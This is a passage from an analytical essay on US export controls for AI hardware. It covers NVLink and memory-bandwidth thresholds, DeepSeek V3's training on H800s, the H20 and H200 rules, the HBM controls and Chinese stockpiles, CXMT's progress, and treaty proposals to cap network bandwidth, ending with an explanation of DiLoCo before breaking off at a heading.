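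Zhao and colleagues report that V3 trained at a respectable 432 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 44% of the H800's 16-bit peak. Counting the work in attention more strictly gives 39%. Fernandez and colleagues reached 41% on H100s with full-speed NVLink, and Meta reached 45%. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because V3 did most of its multiplications on 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak is twice as high. V3 reached about 22% of that peak.

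### What slower links cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V3 shows that a developer can train a strong model when NVLink runs at less than half its normal speed. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024. But nobody has published a training run of the same model on H100s, so the time lost to the slower links is unknown.

The rule's effect may have been small, because V3 relies heavily on a network that the rule didn't slow down. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight InfiniBand NICs in each server as compensation for the slower NVLink, but H100 servers normally also have eight. The H800's NVLink still delivered about 160 GB/s in each direction in practice, compared with 40 GB/s for a NIC. DeepSeek would have needed many of the same techniques on H100s, and would probably still have set aside some processing units for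 communication.

The run was also fairly small. Six operations for each of 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens make

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a 150th of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and a 6,000th of the level at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that ordinary H100 servers become inefficient. Their calculation gives little reason to expect slower links to cause serious trouble at V3's scale. Slower links would probably have affected a dense model more, because large dense models depend more on tensor parallelism.

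Using a mixture of experts affected the efficiency of training much more than any plausible loss from the limited links. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training took 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek's V3 and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense 405-billion-weight model. DeepSeek had already used this design in an earlier model, so the savings can't simply be credited to the export rule, even if scarce hardware encouraged DeepSeek to pursue them.

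The number of chips may have been a tighter limit than their links. DeepSeek designed its network as eight separate networks, one for each GPU in a server. Each had two layers of 64-port switches, which gave the cluster room for 16,384 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints", but they don't specify the constraints. A cluster of the planned size would have had eight times the computing power.

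Links could matter more when people use the finished model. Zhao and colleagues calculate a speed limit for V3, assuming that each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, including one that all tokens share, and consists of about 7,000 numbers. These take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a 400 Gb/s NIC, the exchange for one layer takes

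(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

With 61 layers and two batches taking turns, a user gets at most 67 tokens per second. Over the NVLink of a GB200 NVL72 rack, the limit would be about 1,200. Both numbers are theoretical, and an H100 cluster with the same NICs would also be limited to 67. The difference comes from having 72 GPUs in one scale-up network. The 2022 rule limited the speed of a chip's links but not how many chips they could join.

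### The H20 and the gap in the arithmetic limit

Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. Its performance density of about 2.9 is also below the 3.2 threshold. The new rule no longer limited links, so Nvidia could restore NVLink to 900 GB/s. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's.

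The H20 is a poor substitute for the H800 in training. Matching the arithmetic speed of one H800 takes 6.7 H20s, so DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to train V3 in the same time at the same efficiency.

Decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. A model with 30 billion weights occupies 60 GB at 16 bits per weight. An H20 can read it in 15 milliseconds and an H100 in 18, so a single user gets at most 67 tokens per second from the H20 and 56 from the H100. Counting only the weights, the H100 produces more total output once about 44 people use the model at the same time, because the H20 is then limited by its slower arithmetic. Long conversations favour the H20 again because their larger KV caches add to the data read from memory.

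The 2023 rule had therefore restricted training much more than inference. That distinction became less useful as developers turned to reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of decode. Zhao and colleagues call inference speed a critical bottleneck for reinforcement learning.

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. This brought back limits on link bandwidth and added limits on memory bandwidth. The Congressional Research Service reports that Nvidia then planned another chip for China, the B30, with graphics memory instead of HBM.

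The government reversed course in August 2025 and approved sales of the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 on condition that it received 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a separate law forbids the bureau to charge for export licences. Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the H20, and China effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for its market. Low H20 sales after August could therefore reflect Chinese policy as much as American policy. The period in which the US blocked the H20 was also too short to show much about the chip's importance to Chinese developers.

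### The memory limit of January 2026

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the more powerful H200 and MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials would consider license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

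The H200 is well within the limits, with a TPP of 15,840 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD rates the MI325X at 6,000 GB/s and about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's Rubin far exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 140,000 at 8 bits and memory three times as fast as the limit allows.

This rule is harder to design around than the one from 2022 because a chip has to stay under both of its thresholds, while the 2022 rule exempted any chip that stayed under either of its own. A chip with the H20's arithmetic speed and Rubin's memory bandwidth would therefore not qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security also defined DRAM bandwidth broadly, to include HBM, graphics memory and any other DRAM the chip can reach, unless the exporter already counts that connection as link bandwidth. Exporters had to report link bandwidth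 and have an American laboratory check it, but the rule set no limit on it.

For each product, the total TPP sent to China also could not exceed half of what the company had shipped to customers in the US. The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay any American order or divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. Chinese buyers had to screen remote users of the chips, and military use remained forbidden.

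Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the policy covered only direct exports from the United States. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they would have to pass through the US on the way to China. At the same time, the White House imposed a 25% tariff on such chips, exempting those that stay in the country. This let the government collect its fee as an import duty instead of an export tax.

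The cap on quantity was not very tight. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that up to a million H200s could go to China, which would require two million American sales. It estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 1.3 million by early 2026 and had another 700,000 in stock. If so, the cap at that point was at most 650,000. That is still more than six times the 98,304 GPUs in Meta's test, and each H200 has the same arithmetic speed as Meta's H100s.

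The certificate about American supply could have been much stricter. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that officials applying the rule in good faith would not approve a single licence for the H200, because American demand already far exceeded supply. Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, quote her statement but expect officials to approve at least some applications. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the DRAM shortage an "immediate challenge" for the licences in a letter reported in Bloomberg Law's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). The shortage has since become worse, which should have made it harder to certify supply honestly.

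The government's argument for controlled sales of the H200 was commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that the sales would strengthen the American technology industry. That benefit depends on Chinese companies buying the chips. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said China was rejecting the H200.

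These predictions all date from around the time the rule appeared. Only figures for licences and deliveries could show whether the rule opened the Chinese market or, as Warren expected, kept it closed.

### The arguments over bandwidth thresholds

The main argument for a limit on memory bandwidth is that rules without one allowed exports of the H20. Such a limit is also fairly easy to check, since a laboratory can measure how fast a chip reads its memory.

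The argument for limiting links is that training a large model takes thousands of chips, while a game or a small scientific calculation may need only one. A link limit can therefore make a chip less useful in a large cluster without affecting most other buyers. The H800 doesn't refute this, because the 600 GB/s limit was generous enough to match the A100's NVLink speed. A limit of 100 GB/s would have been much harder to work around. With NVLink that slow, DeepSeek could not have passed tokens between chips in a server faster than they arrived from outside.

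A lower limit, however, would still not cover the NICs and switches that DeepSeek relied on. Software can also partly make up for limited bandwidth, as DeepSeek's scheduling did. A shortage of arithmetic capacity is much harder to make up for in this way, although better model designs reduce how much a developer needs.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 gives each accelerator 392 GB/s each way, or 784 GB/s in total, which is more than the US allowed for Nvidia chips sold to China in 2022. Limiting Nvidia's links achieves little if buyers can get faster ones from Huawei. Memory speed may be a better target for now, because Huawei also needs HBM and the US has restricted sales of HBM stacks sold separately since December 2024.

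A sensible threshold would probably require a chip to stay below limits on both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, as the January 2026 rule did. The case for also limiting link speed is weaker, at least at the speeds regulators have tried.

### Why the effect of one rule is hard to isolate

To measure what a rule did, a researcher would need to know what Chinese developers would have built without it. That can't be observed, and American developers are a poor comparison because they differ in too many other ways, including money and access to newer chips.

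Nvidia could sell H800s freely until late 2023, and developers kept using them afterwards. V3 appeared more than a year after the US restricted the chip it ran on, so comparing only the dates would suggest that the restriction had failed. The Congressional Research Service notes that slow rule-making gives Chinese companies warning and time to stockpile. China's conditions for Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox may also have helped them stockpile, since they require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of GPUs.

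During the same period, Huawei improved its accelerators, model designs became much more efficient, and the US added rules on memory and chipmaking equipment. The Chinese government also sometimes discouraged purchases that the US allowed. Any of these could explain a change in Chinese AI that seems to result from a change in an export threshold.

The outcome a researcher measures also matters. The bureau's stated aim was to slow China's military development, and the quality of a public chatbot is weak evidence of whether that development slowed.

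A narrower question would be much easier to answer: how much does a link limit slow training, and how much of the lost speed can good engineering recover? An operator with a few thousand H100s could train the same model for a few days at several NVLink speeds, once with software written for fast links and once with software rewritten for slow ones, and compare the results.

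## What happened when memory itself was put under export control

The limits on link speed and memory speed applied to finished accelerators. In December 2024, the US also restricted sales of separate HBM stacks to China, mainly to slow Chinese companies that design their own accelerators.

### Why HBM makes a separate target

The US can restrict HBM separately because accelerator makers buy it as finished stacks. Huawei can design an Ascend accelerator and have the Chinese manufacturer SMIC make the processor, but it still needs a source of HBM. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, Huawei was buying its HBM from the three big foreign suppliers, most notably Samsung. Earlier US rules restricted finished accelerators and chipmaking equipment but left Chinese companies largely free to buy HBM.

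A rule on stacks therefore gives the US some influence over accelerators that never leave China.

### The December 2024 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) defines the restricted stacks by their memory bandwidth density:

density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in mm²

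Companies need a licence to send a memory stack to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo if its bandwidth density is above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The bureau chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let accelerator designers use more, smaller stacks instead.

The next table applies the formula to several kinds of memory, using typical areas:

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
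|---|---|---|---|
| One DDR5 chip | 6.4 | 100 | 0.06 |
| One GDDR7 graphics memory chip | 128 | 170 | 0.8 |
| HBM2 stack, early speed | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E stack | 461 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 110 | 7.4 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,254 | 110 | 11.4 |

The threshold cleanly separates HBM from other memory. The bureau notes that every HBM stack in production exceeded it. Ordinary DRAM is so far below the limit that makers of phones and PCs don't have to worry about exceeding it.

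The bureau normally refuses a licence if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in one of these countries, so Huawei can't get around the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. Foreign companies with plants in China can normally get a licence. The HBM rule doesn't cover stacks already packaged with a processor, because the limits on TPP and performance density apply to the finished accelerator.

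The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* covers the slowest stacks, those with densities below 3.3, which in practice means HBM2. CSIS gives that limit as the point where the restrictions on China begin, but the rule's threshold is 2. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since officials told CSIS that they intended to keep allowing HBM2 under strict checks.

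To use the exception, a seller from the US or an allied country has to sell directly to the company that designed the chip, without a distributor, and ship directly to the packaging plant. The finished chip has to stay below the thresholds for restricted accelerators. If the plant's owner isn't from the US or a partner country, the plant has to send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks in them. If there is a discrepancy of more than 1%, the seller can't make further shipments until it has explained the difference. If it can't explain it, it has 60 days to report the problem.

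In a shipment of 10,000 stacks, 100 could go missing without an investigation. Packaging can easily ruin more than 1% of stacks, so sellers presumably have to account for the damaged ones too. The bureau expected only about ten reports a year.

### Foreign factories and chipmaking equipment

Nearly all HBM is made outside the US. The December rule covers it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. CSIS notes that Samsung and SK hynix use American equipment to make all their chips.

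The bureau also restricted equipment that would help China make its own HBM. The new controls cover machines that etch the holes for TSVs, the vertical wires in a stack, if they can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. They also cover machines that remove silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the ends of the wires, and machines for making advanced DRAM.

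A second part of the rule applies to foreign equipment if it contains even one chip made with American tools. The bureau presumes that any chip meets this condition, so the rule could cover nearly every chipmaking machine in the world. But the bureau exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, but not South Korea. CSIS reports that US officials hoped leaving South Korea out would encourage it to adopt similar controls.

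*High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), an AI Frontiers article by Grunewald and Akula, describes several gaps in the controls. The rule doesn't restrict equipment for hybrid bonding, which future generations of HBM will probably need. Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China older lithography machines, which Chinese factories can use to make more advanced chips by exposing each layer several times. The bureau also left CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, off its Entity List of companies that need special licences. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that gets 45% of its revenue from China.

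### HBM as a sign of an AI chip

A foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, can't easily check how fast a customer's chip will be. Customers can lie about its speed, and their contracts may prevent the foundry from studying the design. In 2023, the bureau told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits for AI accelerators, and that a customer could have another company combine several small chips after they left the foundry.

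The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries to presume that any processor made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process was a restricted data-centre chip. A foundry could overcome this presumption if the US government had approved or authorised the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. For packages without HBM, the limit would rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

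Under the rule the bureau wrote in January 2025, HBM would make no difference until 2027, since the limit before then was 30 billion transistors with or without it. The later increases presumably leave room for phone and PC processors, which keep gaining transistors but don't use HBM. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule in November 2026 gave foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer has neither approval nor authorisation.

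HBM is a useful warning sign because nearly all large AI accelerators have it and a packaging company can see it. It is less reliable on its own because a designer can use graphics memory instead, as Nvidia planned to do with the B30. A large chip with graphics memory would still exceed the transistor limit.

The January 2025 rule also corrected the definition of advanced DRAM. The US already restricted equipment and American staff for Chinese factories making DRAM of an "18-nanometre" generation or better. In December 2024, the bureau had defined this as a density of more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, a figure from an industry roadmap that didn't match real products. A 16-gigabit die would have counted as advanced only if it was smaller than 56 square millimetres. The January rule lowered the threshold to 0.20, which raised the size limit for that die to 80 square millimetres.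 It also classed any DRAM die with more than 3,000 TSVs, a feature of HBM, as advanced. The changes extended the restrictions to DRAM factories that the December definition had missed.

### How much HBM Chinese companies stockpiled

The December rule took effect on the 2nd, but companies had until the 31st to comply with its HBM restrictions. Officials had been hinting at such a rule for about nine months. According to Grunewald and Akula, Huawei and Baidu used those months to stockpile 6 million Samsung stacks, and Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month before the restrictions applied. Those 7 million stacks were probably worth over $1 billion, or at least $140 each.

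Other figures suggest the total is roughly right. In *Export Controls and HBM* (December 2024), Wang says China provided 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue that year. Epoch AI puts the world market at $18 billion. If Samsung had about 40% of it, Chinese customers spent $1.4 billion, enough for about 10 million stacks at $140 each. That would be 8% of the world market, but Wang cites an estimate that Chinese accelerators used only 1% of the world's HBM in 2024. Most of the difference was probably stockpiled.

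Grunewald and Akula calculate that the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which have eight stacks each. That is

(6 million + 7 million) ÷ 8 = 1.6 million

This assumes that every accelerator works. For Chinese-made HBM, they do allow for failures. They guess that China could produce about 7 million units in 2026 and that 70% of the finished accelerators would work:

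7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 610,000

They round this to 600,000. Applying the same 70% to the stockpile reduces it from 1.6 million accelerators to 1.1 million.

The article says China could make 7 million "dies", but its result is correct only if these are complete stacks. Single DRAM dies, at eight per stack, would be enough for only about 77,000 accelerators. Even without this ambiguity, Grunewald and Akula describe their estimates of domestic production as highly uncertain.

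Even the lower figure of 1.1 million accelerators would be more than enough for a few large training clusters. At 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, they would have the combined arithmetic speed of about 210,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, or about an eighth of the Rubin units that Nomura expects Nvidia to deliver in 2026.

Leaving a month between the announcement and the deadline was a serious mistake if the aim was to reduce Huawei's output quickly, because more than half the reported stockpile arrived during that month.

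### Has memory limited Huawei?

Kessler, the bureau's head at the time, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI accelerators that year. At eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% yield, that output would require 2.3 million stacks. A stockpile of 13 million would last more than five years at that rate, so processors would have been a tighter limit than memory.

Yet by autumn 2026, Chinese companies were short of memory. In Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), two people familiar with CXMT's plans said Chinese accelerator makers couldn't get enough advanced memory to increase production. Some have turned to unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times more. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised their accelerator prices by 20–50%. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds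 that Cambricon's latest sales were below expectations as chip supply tightened.

Several explanations could reconcile these accounts. Huawei may have made far more accelerators than Kessler expected, or the reports may have exaggerated the stockpile. Companies without a large stockpile, such as Cambricon, may account for most of the shortage. The stockpile may also be unsuitable for newer products, because an accelerator designed for faster memory can't simply use older stacks. Wang says Huawei and Baidu were storing HBM2E, and the stacks in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 average 400 GB/s each, which is consistent with HBM2E.

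The price increases are weak evidence of the export rule's effect. Memory became much more expensive everywhere in 2026, so Chinese accelerators would probably have cost more without any restrictions. The large premium on HBM from unofficial channels is better evidence, because it reflects the difference between Chinese and world prices.

In September 2025, Huawei announced two versions of its Ascend 950 accelerator, each with a different type of Huawei's own HBM. The version for prefill has 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s, half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. The version for training and decode has 144 GB at 4 TB/s, about a fifth of Rubin's bandwidth.

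Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic, so using slower memory for it is a sensible way to save fast HBM. Huawei may also have used slower memory simply to reduce costs. Grunewald and Akula think that CXMT might make most of Huawei's memory, or that Huawei might make it with partners.

TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Ascend 950s already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This shows that Huawei has found memory for a useful number of accelerators, though not how many. The traffic is inference, so it is weak evidence of whether Huawei can supply a frontier training run.

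The total still seems small by American standards. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI points to Huawei's much lower chip production and the poorer energy efficiency of its chips. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from a lack of HBM and how much from a lack of processors, and US rules restrict the equipment used to make both.

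### CXMT's progress

Wang wrote in December 2024 that CXMT had only recently begun mass production of HBM2, eight years after Samsung. He expected CXMT to take another six to eight years to match the best HBM of the time, and perhaps longer because of the new equipment controls.

CXMT has moved faster than that, at least in developing samples. In August 2026, Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* said CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. By October, the company had sent samples to several Chinese accelerator designers and expected to start limited production within two months. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

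One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3, a generation that dates from 2022. On that basis, CXMT has narrowed its lag from about eight years to four, while Samsung has moved on to HBM4.

Yield is the bigger problem. Only 20–30% of CXMT's output meets specifications, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. If all the losses came from stacking and each stack had eight layers, a 25% yield would mean that 84% of layers are stacked successfully, and a 70% yield would mean 96%.

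A rough calculation shows what this costs. An accelerator with eight stacks of eight dies needs 64 good dies. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to use

64 ÷ 0.25 = 256 dies

for each accelerator, compared with 91 at a 70% yield. If CXMT sold those 256 dies as 16-gigabit DDR5 chips at September's contract price of $48, it would earn about $12,300. The worldwide DRAM shortage has therefore made it much more expensive for China to replace foreign HBM.

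CXMT probably has enough wafers to make the memory for a million accelerators a year, even at a 25% yield. With roughly 600 dies per wafer, that would take about 36,000 wafers a month, or 12% of CXMT's capacity if its total is around 300,000. Beijing could decide that this is worth the lost DRAM sales. But CXMT also needs enough machines for stacking and testing, and it hasn't yet begun production on anything like this scale. The shortage that Reuters describes makes Grunewald and Akula's figure of 7 million domestic stacks in 2026 look too high.

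Equipment may become a tighter limit later. CXMT also stockpiled machines, and according to an analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite, it probably has enough for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. After that, they expect the company to have trouble increasing production and developing newer generations.

### HBM in the US–China negotiations

Beijing has treated the HBM controls as something to bargain over. China's commerce ministry objected that the December 2024 rule stretched the concept of national security and disrupted normal trade. Chinese industry groups warned their members that American chips were unreliable. The day after the US announced the rule, China banned in principle exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and other electronics companies use.

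The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the US to relax the HBM controls as part of a trade deal. The US has since allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which has six stacks of HBM3E. A million H200s would bring six million of these stacks into China, each much faster than the HBM2E in the stockpile. The H200s would let Chinese developers train larger models but wouldn't help Huawei build accelerators.

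Each side has also suspended some of its restrictions. In September 2025, the US issued the Affiliates Rule to extend the Entity List's restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of companies on the list. That November, it suspended the rule for a year as part of the trade talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. China has extended its suspension of the mineral export ban until 27 January 2027, according to 王's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

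Extensions of about two months suggest both governments want to keep these measures available as threats. The negotiations also seem to have protected CXMT. The bureau was reportedly considering adding the company to the Entity List in May 2025, but Grunewald and Akula think it shelved the plan for diplomatic reasons. Companies that expect the rules to change also have a reason to stockpile while they can.

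### The arguments for tightening and relaxing the controls

Supporters of the controls think the next few years matter most. Every accelerator Huawei can't build now leaves Chinese developers and the Chinese military with less computing power, even if CXMT eventually catches up. Grunewald and Akula argue that foreign HBM is so much better and more plentiful than Chinese HBM that controls can still make a large difference. They also think the controls complement H200 sales, because it makes little sense to supply Huawei with the memory it needs to compete if American chips are meant to keep Chinese customers from buying Huawei's.

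They propose putting CXMT on the Entity List, restricting hybrid-bonding equipment and pressing the Netherlands to stop servicing lithography machines in China. They would also announce new controls with very little warning, even if that annoyed allies. For enforcement, they want rewards for whistleblowers and a 60% increase in the bureau's budget, to $303 million. They suggest basing limits on what China can mass-produce, because a rule that blocks only the newest American and Korean products could still allow sales that ease a serious Chinese shortage.

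Critics worry that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent. Wang attributes China's late start in HBM more to underinvestment than to export controls. Chinese memory makers saw little demand for HBM, and even Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019 for that reason. While Huawei could buy from Samsung, CXMT had no large customer for HBM. The December 2024 rule gave it several, which now have to accept expensive, mediocre stacks while CXMT learns to make better ones. Wang still expected the controls to hurt Chinese accelerators by making progress slower and more expensive, but not to stop it.

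Reuters' timeline weakens this argument a little. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, so at least some of the work probably started before the rule. But officials had been signalling a rule for most of that year, and the earlier restrictions on Nvidia's chips had already given China a reason to build its own supply. Critics could reasonably count both the signals and the earlier restrictions as part of the cause.

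Allied companies also have a complaint, but how strong it is depends on what they sell. Samsung lost the most from the HBM rule at first, but memory makers now have more orders than they can fill. By the estimate above, China brought Samsung about $1.4 billion in HBM revenue in all of 2024. Bernstein puts Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone at $8.7 billion. Equipment makers have a stronger case, because China is one of their largest markets and a Chinese competitor that replaces their machines may keep the customers permanently.

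The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* suggests that the controls benefit Nvidia, AMD and other accelerator designers by leaving more HBM for them. The benefit was probably small, because China mostly bought older HBM2E, which the newest accelerators don't use. Suppliers would have had to convert their production lines to newer HBM first.

On the evidence so far, the supporters have the better case for the short term. Chinese companies wouldn't pay several times the normal price for HBM, or start production with yields of 20–30%, if they had enough of it. The critics may still be right about the long term, since CXMT went from HBM2 to something close to HBM3 in about two years.

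### What would settle the dispute

The most useful figure would be the number of working HBM stacks that Chinese companies make each quarter. Product announcements are less useful because a company can send customers samples long before it can make millions of stacks. CXMT's yield would help explain the trend. A rise to 60 or 70% by the end of 2027 would support the critics, especially if CXMT used Chinese machines. If yields stayed near 25%, or production stopped growing once the stockpiled equipment was in use, the controls would look more effective.

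An analyst would need to know how many finished processors Huawei has in storage to find out whether memory limits its accelerator production. If a growing number of processors were waiting for HBM, more stacks would directly increase the number of accelerators. If Huawei instead had unused HBM, tighter memory controls would achieve little until it could make more processors.

Neither figure would show how quickly CXMT would have improved without the rule. Its investment plans from before 2024 would be the best guide, particularly if they included dates for HBM3 and the number of wafers it meant to use, but CXMT hasn't published them.

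## Would slower networks prevent large training runs?

DeepSeek worked around the H800's slower links, but limits on networking could be far stricter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes such a limit for treaties that restrict large training runs.

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre's chips into pods of about 128. Links inside a pod would run at 400 Gb/s or more, but its connection to the outside would carry perhaps 1 Mb/s. That is enough for people to exchange text with a finished model, but training one model across many pods requires exchanging a number for every weight, which is too much data for such a slow link. They want the limit to make large training runs take about 100 times longer.

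The limit would be built into special networking equipment with a physical switch between slow and fast modes. Inspectors could check the switch with cameras and random visits, without seeing the developer's code, data or weights. They would also have to monitor the supply of network equipment and shield pods against radio links, since even a connection at 5G phone speeds could be enough for training.

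At 1 Mb/s, loading Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow fast mode occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Inspectors would need to supervise those periods closely, because the faster link can also carry training data.

Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have the system ready in less than two years. It would work with existing chips, and officials could change the limits later. But a government that left the treaty could restore its fast network just as easily.

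Limits of this kind are common in proposals for AI treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals and finds restrictions on bandwidth or latency in five, though Scher is the lead author of two of those.

### Where the figure of 1 Mb/s comes from

Scher and Thiergart start with the Llama model, which Meta trained in groups of 128 H100s. At 16 bits per number, one set of gradients takes up about 810 GB. Each group finished a step in 6.2 seconds, so ordinary training needs

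810 ÷ 6.2 = 131 GB/s

in each direction. For inference, they scale up Meta's published speed for reading users' questions to 40,000 tokens per second for a pod. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less than training.

They then assume that better methods could cut training traffic 10,000-fold, by exchanging results 100 times less often and compressing them 100-fold. Training would still need 13 MB/s, about 100 times more than a limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s), which would still allow inference.

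Pipeline parallelism, which places different layers of a model in different pods, sends less data than exchanging gradients, but the traffic grows with the number of tokens processed. For a model with unusually narrow layers, Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 1 Mb/s link could carry the intermediate results for 12.5 tokens per second. With 100-fold compression, training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

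The paper describes its numbers as illustrative. Its weakest assumption is probably the 10,000-fold reduction, because it multiplies results from separate experiments. The compression figure also comes from fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, and may not hold for training one from scratch.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

A similar limit could be built into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the "fixed set", an idea from a 2024 report led by Kulp at the research institute RAND. The manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod and authorise each one to connect at high speed only to other chips in that pod. The chips would test for unauthorised changes and stop working if they found any.

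This would need fewer inspections than a switch in the data centre, but it couldn't be added to existing chips. Repairs would also be awkward. At the failure rates in Meta's records, a pod of 128 GPUs would have a failure every 10 to 27 days. Not every failure requires a new chip, but the pod would need a secure way to accept replacements, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question.

They also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip could exchange data with. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity, and a regulator could raise or lower the cap. This would suit a licensing system, but anyone who could forge the regulator's instructions could remove the cap.

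O'Gara and colleagues expect better methods of decentralised training to become a larger problem for both designs.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is the best-known method of low-communication training, in which groups of accelerators work alone for many steps and combine results only occasionally. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind. One round works like this:

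1. Each of M groups receives the same copy of the model, with weights w.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from w. This gives its total change, Δ.
4. The groups average their changes in an all-reduce.
5. Every group applies the averaged change to w and starts the next round from the result.

In the simplest version, the last step is

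new w = w − η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

This formula is almost the same as in ordinary training, except that each Δ contains hundreds of steps of progress instead of one gradient. With η = 1, the new weights are the average of the groups' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked much better than plain averaging.

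The main test of DiLoCo used a model with 150 million weights, eight groups and 500 steps between exchanges. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and compute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The model had completed 24,000 steps of ordinary training before DiLoCo began, but starting DiLoCo from scratch made little difference.

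Waiting longer between exchanges had a modest cost. Perplexity was 2.9% higher with exchanges every 1,000 steps than with exchanges every 50.

### The streaming version

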